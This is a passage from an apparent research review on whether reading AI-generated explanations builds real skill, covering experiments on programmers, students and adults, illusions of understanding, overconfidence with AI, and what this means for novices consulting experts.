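Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no money and can't easily borrow it, since a lender can't repossess what someone has learned. The most they can offer is to work for free, and automation makes their labor worth less. In some cases people end up worse off overall, because the slower growth outweighs the early gain from automation.

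The model can also give the opposite result. If AI saves the best experts enough time to run more projects at once, each may take on more novices than before, and their skill spreads faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, because employment has weakened for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI. But the evidence that graduates are moving to less prestigious firms is anecdotal, and nobody has tracked who ends up training them.

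Both models treat teaching as something the expert sells, and in Ide's baseline version the expert learns nothing from it. If teaching also improves the teacher, the best experts get less practice when they lose novices, and the less skilled experts who take on those novices get more. Both effects would depend on whether novices still bring the experts their questions or ask a chatbot first.

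## Do readers of generated explanations gain skill?

A novice who asks a chatbot first usually gets a usable answer within seconds, but she may not learn enough from it to solve the next problem herself. If she never learns to solve such problems herself, she won't become the senior colleague whom other people ask, even if her work looks good in the meantime.

### Why the chatbot has to be taken away

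Researchers can tell whether readers have gained skill only by giving them an *unaided test*, which they take without the AI tool. Many studies have instead measured what people produce while they still have the tool.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. Students who had learned with AI did slightly better in exams than those who hadn't (an effect size of 0.14), but chance could easily explain the difference. The effect was 0.76 in the three studies that let the AI group use the tool during the exam, and −0.06, or practically zero, in the seven that didn't.

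Other fields have the same problem. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a meta-analysis of 69 studies for setting out to measure student learning but reporting an effect of 0.7 on "academic performance" instead. The paper also cites a study in which students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI assistant, but the improvement shrank once they lost the assistant.

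### Programmers learning a new library

The experiment closest to this report's subject is in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run, and writing code that fetches records and handles any that are missing.

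All participants had written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question, 27-point quiz without AI, which tested reading code, finding faults and the ideas behind Trio. The researchers checked screen recordings because in two early pilots about a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI had used it anyway.

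The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, an effect size of 0.738. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who worked without AI outscored about 77% of the AI group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance. But everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, meaning percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. These figures are slightly inconsistent with the published gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%. By either figure, the AI group scored about a quarter lower than the group without AI.

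The gap was widest on debugging questions. People typically ran into three errors while working without AI and one while working with it. Some of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to wait for a function to finish, and people had to work out the cause before they could continue. Shen and Tamkin think that working through these errors taught them to debug.

#### Six ways of using the assistant

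The AI group's average hides very different results. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
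| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix their errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows all asked for explanations, and by my calculation they averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. Those who repeatedly had AI fix their errors scored lowest and took longest, so hurrying doesn't explain their low scores. Typing out the AI's code by hand made no noticeable difference compared with pasting it.

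But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and Anthropic says the analysis doesn't show that the choice caused the scores. Programmers who were more curious, or who already knew more about this kind of programming, may have asked more about concepts and would have done well anyway. If the 12 who asked for explanations would have scored 75% without AI and the other 12 would have scored 59%, the average without AI would still be 67%, but using AI would have lowered the first group's average by six points and the second group's by 26. The safest reading is that asking for explanations lowered scores much less than asking for finished code. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

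Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and nobody's job depended on learning Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents, which require even less from the programmer than chat assistants do, would reduce learning further.

### When the answer is there for the asking

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that assigned nearly a thousand mathematics students in a Turkish high school to different kinds of help. The trial ran in autumn 2023, in about fifty classes, with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

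Some students practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a guarded version that gave teacher-prepared hints and withheld the solution. A third group had only a textbook and notes. The plain chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48% and the guarded one by 127%. When the students then worked alone, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the third group. This 17% is a relative difference, unlike the 17 points in the programming experiment. The guarded version removed most of the harm, but its users learned no more than the third group.

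Bastani and colleagues found that students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Both chatbots ran on the same model, and the students practised the same material for the same time, so the difference in results must come from the kind of help each chatbot gave. The study provides some of the strongest evidence in this literature.

#### Fifteen minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter online experiments with 1,222 adults. In each, some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through a set of problems. The researchers had given it the correct solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

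| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but equally weak people in the other group could pass the cut-off with AI's help. The improved version used a pretest to exclude people instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions.

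Some of the drop was unwillingness to try. People had just lost a tool that solved everything for them, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. But even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, and the rest came from wrong answers. I doubt that adults forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, so they may have been working less carefully or missed the practice that the other group had just had. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and accept that the effect might not last even a few hours.

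In the improved fractions experiment, results also varied with how people used the AI. The 61% who said they had mostly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the people who never had AI (77%). The two groups of AI users had done about equally well on the pretest, so starting skill is a less likely explanation than it is for the programmers, but differences in motivation could still explain the gap.

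### A trial in which AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a learning gain from an ordinary chatbot with no safeguards. In spring 2025 they gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in some rooms could use AI, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. The others had only Google, Wikipedia and the library. Everyone then took a short test without help, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, also without help.

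Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test (63.5% against 56.3%). A week later, they were 3.9 points ahead (53.9% against 50%), an effect of 0.21, and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 higher. If AI made no difference, gaps as large as those in the later results would occur about 7 or 8% of the time, so the evidence for a lasting gain is suggestive but not strong.

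Another weakness of the immediate result is that more of the students in the AI rooms broke the rules during the first test, for instance by looking things up. Excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the immediate effect from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

Both groups worked for about the same time, but the AI group spent more of it reading and searching and less of it writing. Most AI users asked for explanations, and only 9%, probably fewer than ten students, used AI purely to do the work. The essays these few handed in were rated 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of the students without AI. A week later, their unaided essays and test scores were slightly below those of the students without AI, though with so few people the differences could be chance. The students who had asked for explanations were still ahead of those without AI on the test.

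The contrast with the programming experiment may come partly from differences in what the tests measured. Contractor and Reyes mostly tested what students knew about a topic, and a student can pick up facts from a good explanation even if AI writes the essay. Shen and Tamkin tested whether people could understand and debug the kind of code that the assistant had offered to write for them. Expertise requires both facts and practice at using them, and reading an explanation can provide the facts without much of the practice.

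### Steering people towards explanations

If people who ask for explanations are simply better learners, getting others to ask for them shouldn't help. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that tested this by giving learners the same tool and randomly varying how they could use it or what advice they got.

| What researchers changed | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
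| Written advice on using AI (one experiment) | +0.22 |
| Hints in place of solutions, in the Turkish school | +0.18 |
| Having to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Written advice on using AI (another experiment) | No gain, though students pasted in fewer questions |
| A tutor that guides students step by step | No clear difference from ChatGPT |

Four of the six helped, so the way people use AI seems to affect what they learn. But the effect is usually small, and it is measured against other people who used AI. A gain of 0.18 in the Turkish school only brought students back to about where they would have been with a textbook.

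### Explanations after an attempt

Learners can also try a problem before they see any explanation. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of how academic fields use language models, describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which some participants tried mathematics problems before seeing the answer and others saw the answer first. Those who saw a generated explanation did better on later test questions than those who saw only the correct answer. GPT-4 had written the explanations in advance, so participants could not ask it to solve the problems for them.

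A newer experiment was less favourable to explanations. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations about fences. Their screening question asked for an equation linking the sides of a field beside a river, given 200 feet of fencing and no fence on the river side. Only people who got it wrong could take part. They then tried three harder problems. After each attempt they received one of four kinds of feedback, chosen at random:

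- the correct equation and nothing else;
- the equation with a standard written explanation and a diagram;
- the same, plus a generated explanation of their own mistake;
- a chat with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies.

One participant had to fence a yard with 500 feet of fencing, leaving a 10-foot gap for a gate on a side of length x. The participant first wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate changed the total, and the participant removed a whole side. When the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side, the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

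The tutor brought people to a correct equation after 64% of their mistakes. On later test questions like the ones they had practised, the tutored group scored 9 percentage points higher than people who had read explanations, an effect size of 0.24. A difference that large would arise by chance a little under 5% of the time. The tutored group did no better on a question that combined several of the skills, or on one like the screening question.

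Neither kind of written explanation reliably beat the bare answer, and adding an explanation of a person's own mistake to the standard one had no measurable benefit. This casts some doubt on the idea that chatbots teach well because they can answer each person's own question. Asher and colleagues suggest that the personal explanation may have been redundant because people had the standard one as well. They also note that earlier research generally favours explanations over bare answers, and that beginners may be least able to use explanations.

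The tutored group spent 13.3 minutes on the lesson, compared with about 7 for the other groups. The other groups didn't get extra practice to make up the difference, so the experiment can't show whether the tutored group learned more because of the guiding questions or because they spent longer on the problems.

### AI explanations against human ones

Two studies compared generated teaching with teaching by people. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari had 274 people work on mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% without hints. Gains were higher with ChatGPT's hints than with the tutors' hints in every subject, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

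The larger study, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), used live tutoring. In summer 2026, 2,383 people took part of a practice GRE, the American graduate school admission exam. They then spent an hour on a video call with an expert human tutor, in a text chat with one of 13 AI tutors, or watching unrelated videos. Afterward, they took a second test with different questions on their own.

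People with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than the video watchers, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Their gain was 0.58 points smaller than with human tutors, which is within the margin of about 4 points that the researchers had set beforehand for calling the two equivalent. The results showed equivalence for the mathematics section but not for the verbal one, where human tutors did better on average. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents an hour, compared with $75 for a human tutor.

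The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the tutors' explanations contributed, because the video watchers did no practice during the hour and practice alone might have produced much of the gain. In the mathematics sessions, people who solved more practice problems also gained more. Judging by the statistics, the comparison also seems to rest on a small number of human tutors. Handshake AI funded the study, and its own researchers carried it out.

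Both studies also used material that many textbooks already explain, so an expert tutor has little relevant knowledge that a model lacks. Neither study could show how well a chatbot explains something that only a few people know, such as the cause of the supplier's month-end fault.

### When people keep the tool for months

An hour with an AI tutor in a paid study differs greatly from months of lessons in which students can ignore it. Oreopoulos and Low put Khanmigo, a tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, into remedial mathematics lessons at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Asher and colleagues report that nearly every student tried it, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Just 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or any reasoning.

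Scores on standardised tests rose by 0.06 to 0.08 a year, about the same gain as from Khan Academy's exercises without a chatbot. Human tutoring typically raises scores by 0.32. Khanmigo responds only when students ask for help, whereas the tutor in the fences experiment stepped in after every mistake.

Automatic help doesn't guarantee a gain either. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an experiment by Pankiewicz and Baker in which 248 programming students took tests two months apart. Some got explanations from GPT-4o when the computer rejected their code, but they scored no higher than the others on the final test, which they took without that help. In a similar trial with 257 beginners, nearly all the benefits disappeared when researchers switched the explanations off.

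*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period than the experiments, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. It finds that students spent less time on problems and gained less knowledge from them. Its evidence of cause is weaker than that of the experiments because nobody assigned the students to use AI. The study instead infers AI's effect by comparing problems a chatbot could easily solve with others, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

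### What separates the gains from the losses

The trials differ in whether people had to try before getting help, whether they got explanations or solutions, how long they used the tool, and how soon afterward they took the test.

| Trial | Attempt first? | What people got | Length of use | Delay before test | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, new library | No | Code or explanations, as they chose | Up to 35 minutes | None | 17 points lower than without AI |
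| Turkish school, plain chatbot | No | Solutions on request | Four sessions | Short | 17% lower than without AI |
| Turkish school, guarded chatbot | No | Hints | Four sessions | Short | About the same as without AI |
| Fractions and reading | No | Mostly solutions | About 10 minutes | None | 6 to 17 points lower than without AI |
| Undergraduates, new topic | No | Mostly explanations | Up to 35 minutes | One week | 4 points higher than without AI |
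| Fences, written explanations | Yes | Explanations | 7 minutes | None | No reliable gain over the bare answer |
| Fences, guiding questions | Yes | Questions | 13 minutes | None | 9 points higher than with written explanations |
| Exam tutoring | Yes, in a pretest | Lessons and practice | One hour | None | 6 points higher than with no tutoring |
| Programming errors | Yes | Explanations | Up to two months | None | No difference |
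| Khanmigo in 18 schools | No | Hints on request | Two years | Varied | Slightly higher |

Length of use doesn't explain why the results differ. People did worse after ten minutes with GPT-5 and better after 35 minutes with GPT-4o, while two years of Khanmigo made little difference.

The timing of the tests can't explain the mixed results either, because most trials tested people straight away, whether they found gains or losses. The Middlebury students' lead roughly halved in a week, though the data can't rule out that it stayed the same. Less is known about how long losses last, but Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates still did worse some time after using AI in their coursework.

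Requiring an attempt looks promising, since none of the trials that required one found a loss. But most of those trials had no comparison group that practised alone, and the undergraduates and the users of the guarded chatbot avoided a loss without that requirement.

Whether people get explanations or finished solutions best explains why the results differ. The losses come from trials in which many people got finished solutions, and within those trials, people who asked for hints or explanations did about as well as people without AI. The Turkish school experiment is the best test because its two chatbots gave different kinds of help, while length of use and delay were the same. Results from the other experiments that steered people away from finished answers mostly support this explanation.

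Getting a hint and having to try a problem before seeing the answer may both help because learners still have to finish the problem themselves, and so practise what the test will measure. This would also explain why a written explanation added so little in the fences experiment, where everybody had already tried the problem and seen the right equation.

The studies also differ in what the comparison group did, which matters nearly as much. AI looked best against an hour of unrelated videos, and did less well against people who spent the time practising. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of this research, finds that gains depend on how a tutor structures its help, how engaged learners are, what researchers compare the tutor with and when they test. It also finds far less evidence about lasting skill than about short-term results.

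#### People who already have skill

Nearly all of these learners were beginners in what they were studying, while many readers of generated explanations are experienced people at work. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI assistant to draft documents. Using it improved senior lawyers' later work without the assistant, but not junior lawyers'. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to see why a draft was good and copy what it did well.

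Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data analysis with AI but not after they lost access to it. That study's researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton. If this pattern holds generally, generated explanations would help most with keeping experts' skills up to date and least with producing new experts.

#### How old the models were

The students in Turkey used GPT-4 in 2023, and Kumar's experiment used explanations from the same model. The programmers and the Middlebury students used GPT-4o, from 2024. The fractions and reading experiments used GPT-5, from 2025. Only the fences and exam-tutoring trials used models from 2026, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and both found some gain from AI tutoring.

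That could mean newer models teach better, but those two trials also made people try problems before getting help, and that design may explain the results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people did worse after using AI even though it had the correct solution to every problem, so more accurate answers would not have prevented the harm. A more capable model can help people who want to learn by asking better questions and explaining more clearly, but it can also do more of the work for people who aren't trying to learn.

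## Why quick explanations can feel like understanding

People who let a model do their work don't always notice that they are learning less. The Turkish students who practised with the plain chatbot did worse once they had to work alone, but *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) notes that they did not recognise the drop.

People have an *illusion of understanding* when they believe they understand something better than a test taken without help shows. This matters to experts because people often decide whether to ask an expert based on how well they feel they understand the problem.

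### Judging by ease

People can't inspect their own understanding directly, so they go by signs such as how easily they followed an explanation. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites experiments by Koriat and Bjork, who found strong overconfidence when material felt easy to take in. It also cites Bjork and Bjork, who showed that students confuse how easily they can recall something now with how firmly they have stored it. A student who has just read a page can recall most of it, and may assume she will still know it next month.

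Difficulty warns people that they haven't understood something yet, as when they have to read a paragraph three times. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent AI answers weaken such warnings, so people, especially novices, tend to accept an answer instead of checking it.

#### Rate, explain, rate again

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) devised a simple way to show people how little they understood. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes what participants did:

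1. They learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, showing how each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
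5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how zippers work, because they found out how little they could explain. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and they have found it in children and in both novice and expert adults.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This makes sense for facts, because people can quickly tell whether they remember a capital city. With mechanisms, they may mistake knowing how to use something for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A programmer who successfully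 follows a generated guide may similarly feel that she understands the software until it breaks.

In this experiment, people corrected their ratings of their own understanding after trying to write an explanation. Someone who asks a chatbot how a zipper works gets an explanation without first trying to write one.

### What searching the internet did

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) asked whether easy access to answers has a similar effect. According to the University of Florida, they ran nine experiments with at least 302 participants each. People first answered common questions, such as why there are leap years. Some had to search the internet for the answers, and others were not allowed to. Everyone then rated how well they could explain other topics.

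Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even on topics unrelated to their searches. Looking up leap years couldn't have taught them anything about those topics, so the higher ratings didn't come from new knowledge.

According to the paper's summary, quoted by the Information Literacy Weblog (2015), the effect remained when both groups spent the same time and saw the same content, and it didn't come from general overconfidence. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four further experiments that reproduced the effect. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

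A chatbot also provides answers on request, so it might have the same effect. But people may more easily remember that an answer came from a chatbot than from a search engine, because the chatbot replies to them in sentences. The AI experiments have had mixed results.

### Guessed and actual scores with AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave adults 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants had to send GPT-4o at least one message about each problem in a chat window. Afterwards they guessed how many they had solved. A second experiment added a group without AI and promised a small payment for accurate guesses.

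| Group | People | Guessed score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 246 | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 245 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 207 | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

In the first experiment, the researchers compared AI users with people from an older study who had worked without AI, and judged that the AI users overestimated their scores by about twice as much. In the second, both groups came from the same study and overestimated by about the same amount. ChatGPT raised scores and guesses together, so it made people neither more overconfident nor better at judging their own scores.

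Much of the AI users' error seems to have come from overrating ChatGPT. After the first experiment, they guessed it would solve 17.7 of the problems by itself, but it averaged 13.65. Most had relied on it heavily, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

Before starting the first experiment, participants guessed that they would solve 11.6 problems without AI. After roughly 40 minutes with ChatGPT, they still guessed 11.6. Unlike the people who searched the internet, they did not come to think more highly of their own ability. This may be because they were asked to leave the AI out of their guess, and perhaps also because they were solving puzzles rather than reading explanations.

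#### Who overestimates most

In the first experiment, the 110 people with the lowest scores overestimated their scores by 4.5 problems on average, and the 22 with the highest scores by 1.7. Luck exaggerates such differences, because some people with low scores were unlucky and had reason to expect better. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes this point about similar findings and says that researchers disagree about how much luck explains.

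People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their performance slightly more in both experiments. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that such knowledge may be too technical to help people use AI well.

Weaker performers may also be more easily misled in other tasks. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had 132 people solve puzzles about the order of six objects. Less able participants rated their ability higher when they had AI help. Once the help was gone, frequent users placed 4.2 objects correctly on average, compared with 5.0 for similar people who hadn't used it. Wu and colleagues suggest that participants' misjudgment of their own ability may have contributed to weaker learning, but the experiment doesn't establish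 that.

#### Whether practice helps

The LSAT experiments lasted one session, so they can't show whether people's guesses improve as they get used to AI. In a chess study that INSEAD Knowledge describes, students who could ask for AI help at any time learned less than half as much as students for whom the system controlled when they got help. The first group knew they were relying on AI too much, but their use kept rising. The study measured reliance, not confidence, but it suggests that people who see a problem with their habits don't necessarily change them.

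#### Speed

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that experienced open-source developers felt faster with AI but were slower. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) note in *(Im)Paired Programming* that Becker and colleagues have since acknowledged flaws in the evaluation, including selection bias. This bias could arise if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to do any tasks without it, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

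The METR finding is therefore best treated as a historical result, because it concerned tools from early 2025 and current agents do far more of the work. It is still a reason not to rely on people's own estimates of time saved, which can be too high or too low.

### When people know they learned less

Several experiments found no sign that AI users thought they had learned more than they had. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment with the Trio library, the programmers without AI reported learning more than those with it, and they also scored higher on the quiz. Some in the AI group said they had been "lazy" or still had many gaps in their understanding.

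However, the programmers filled in that survey after the quiz. Struggling with 14 questions may have shown them how little they had learned, much as writing an explanation did for the people who had rated their knowledge of zippers. People who use AI to finish a task at work usually don't take a quiz afterward, so they may not notice when they have learned little.

Balepur and colleagues also found people who recognised that they understood less. They had 54 computer science students build a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One tool, an agent, edited the students' code directly. The other, a chatbot, gave only short generic examples, so students had to write the code themselves. When asked questions about their own code, students with the agent scored much lower, with an effect size above 0.8, and they reported weaker understanding. They still preferred the agent because it was quick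 and easy to use.

So people can choose convenience even when they know they don't understand. A student who needs a working web page by Friday may reasonably decide not to learn how it works. She would ask an expert no more questions than a student who wrongly believed she understood her code.

In a fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues with 704 people, participants underestimated their scores on the unaided test. Those who had practised without AI guessed 0.93 questions too low on average, and those who had practised with AI alone guessed 0.53 too low, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result may not apply to subjects that are new to people, because most adults are familiar with fractions and may remember finding them hard at school.

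Some participants saw messages between problems that told them how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills. These messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about 50%. Someone who would otherwise get 60% right would get about 69%. Offering more points for working unaided had no clear effect.

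The messages may have helped people notice which parts of the practice they were skipping. They probably didn't work by reducing overconfidence, since people in this experiment already underestimated their scores.

### High ratings without a test of learning

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking readers how good they are. In Deriyeva and Paassen (2025), *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, twelve people with university teaching experience compared three versions of a dashboard that charts what a student has mastered. One had no explanations, one had explanations by human teachers and one had explanations by a language model. The participants preferred the model's text to the teachers' by 0.95 for advice on what to study next and by 1.34 for descriptions of the student's skills, both large effects.

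The two students on the dashboards were simulated, so the teachers' preference for the model's explanations can't show whether a student who read them would study more effectively. The preference is still useful evidence about clarity and detail, and the teachers may have been right that the model wrote better explanations.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations of charts that show how AI systems reach their decisions. AI-generated explanations raised readers' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. People with less experience of such charts gained more. They had more to learn, but were also less able to notice a misleading explanation.

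An explanation can be rated highly without helping people learn. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), language models gave high ratings to generated explanations of a problem-solving strategy, but people who read the explanations did no better than people who worked the strategy out for themselves. Short expert-written explanations that focused on the main rule helped learners who started out stronger. These comparisons involved small subgroups, so they are only suggestive.

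Ratings of understanding can also match performance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people AI predictions for LSAT questions with different kinds of support. Those who read generated explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 55.5% for those who read expert explanations and 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction. The group with generated explanations also gave the highest ratings for understanding. But they had the explanations in front of them while answering, so the study did not test how well they could answer without them.

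### Is it an illusion if the tool is always there?

Illusions of understanding existed before chatbots. Rozenblit and Keil observed them in participants who had no AI, and *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes overestimating one's knowledge as the norm among learners. A clear lecturer or a well-written textbook can give students the same illusion. If AI-generated explanations are no worse in this respect, the illusion is a reason to test students, whatever they learn from, rather than an objection to AI.

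The feeling may also be accurate if people who rate themselves more highly after searching are counting what they can quickly find out. In a piece about the search experiments, a writer for The Psychologist looked up why golf balls have dimples. The writer concluded that this was a reminder that knowledge about American food was a click away, "for as long as I have a phone in my hand", though it didn't make the writer an authority on the subject.

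Fisher, Goddu and Keil offer a partial answer. In one experiment, people who had searched for information expected their brains to be more active while answering unrelated questions than people who hadn't searched. Having a phone nearby wouldn't give them a reason to expect this, so they do seem to have confused what they could look up with what they knew.

The LSAT experiments raise a different problem for the defence, because people overestimated their scores even with the tool available. Better models may reduce that error without people's judgement improving. Someone who guesses 17 out of 20 is wrong if the chatbot solves 13 or 14 but right if it solves 17. As models improve, people's confidence in what they can do with AI should therefore become more accurate for common problems, but it may not for problems that depend on a local fact, such as the supplier's month-end fault.

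#### A test that would separate the two views

Researchers could randomly assign people to study an unfamiliar system from either a chatbot's explanations or an expert's written guide. Participants would then predict how they would score on a ten-question test working alone and working with a chatbot. A few weeks later, they would take equivalent tests both ways. Some questions would depend on facts the chatbot could not access.

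If both groups predicted they would score 8 out of 10 working alone and then scored 5, their illusion of understanding would be the kind that any clear explanation can cause. If the chatbot group predicted 8 and scored 4, while the other group predicted 6 and scored 5, the generated explanations would have made the illusion worse.

The scores with a chatbot would show whether people are right to rely on it. Suppose the readers predicted they would score 9 with the chatbot. If they did, their confidence would do little harm as long as they had access to it. If they scored 6 because they accepted wrong answers to the questions with missing facts, their confidence would be a problem even if they always had the chatbot.

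The researchers should also let people pay a small part of their reward to consult an expert on any question. That would show whether people can tell when they need an expert, which matters more for experts than how people rate their own understanding.

### What overconfidence costs experts

Suppose a small company has used a chatbot to set up its payment system. An expert check would cost $200, and a serious mistake would cost $2,000. The owner has read a clear explanation of every step and is 95% sure that the setup is right. By that estimate, the expected cost of a mistake is $100, so the check isn't worth paying for. If the real chance that it's right is only 75%, the expected cost is $500, and the owner should have hired the expert, assuming the expert would catch the mistake.

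In this case the expert loses work that would have been worth more to the owner than its price. Unlike the customers Tailwind lost, this owner still needs what the expert sells but doesn't know it.

The LSAT results suggest that people's confidence is a poor guide to which answers they should check with an expert. In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues found that average confidence was 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. Between one correct and one wrong answer from the same person, that person would have been more confident in the correct one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was almost the same for people without AI, so chatbots may not make this worse. But people without a chatbot often have no answer at all and have to ask someone.

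People seem to be asking each other less. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they program with AI, they less often search documentation and forums, read documentation, or talk problems through with colleagues. They also reported losing track more often of what their code is supposed to do. These are their own impressions, and they could be asking fewer questions because AI gives them good answers.

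Interviews with junior developers suggest that people recognise some of the limits of AI. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports that in 12 of 13 interviews, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something or which library to choose. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the design of the whole system, which a model mostly can't learn from public text. If this is typical, experts still get the questions they are most useful for.

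The harder case is a question that only looks routine. A junior developer who asks a chatbot how to retry a failed payment will get a sensible answer, but it won't include the fact that the card company blocks a card after four failures. Because she thinks she has solved the problem, she has no reason to ask a senior developer about it.

A senior colleague could catch some of these cases by asking juniors to explain a change in their own words before approving it. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their own understanding lower after they had to write explanations, and a junior who can't say why the limit is three attempts may realise that she needs to ask. This would take the senior's time, and it would work only if the junior wrote the explanation herself.
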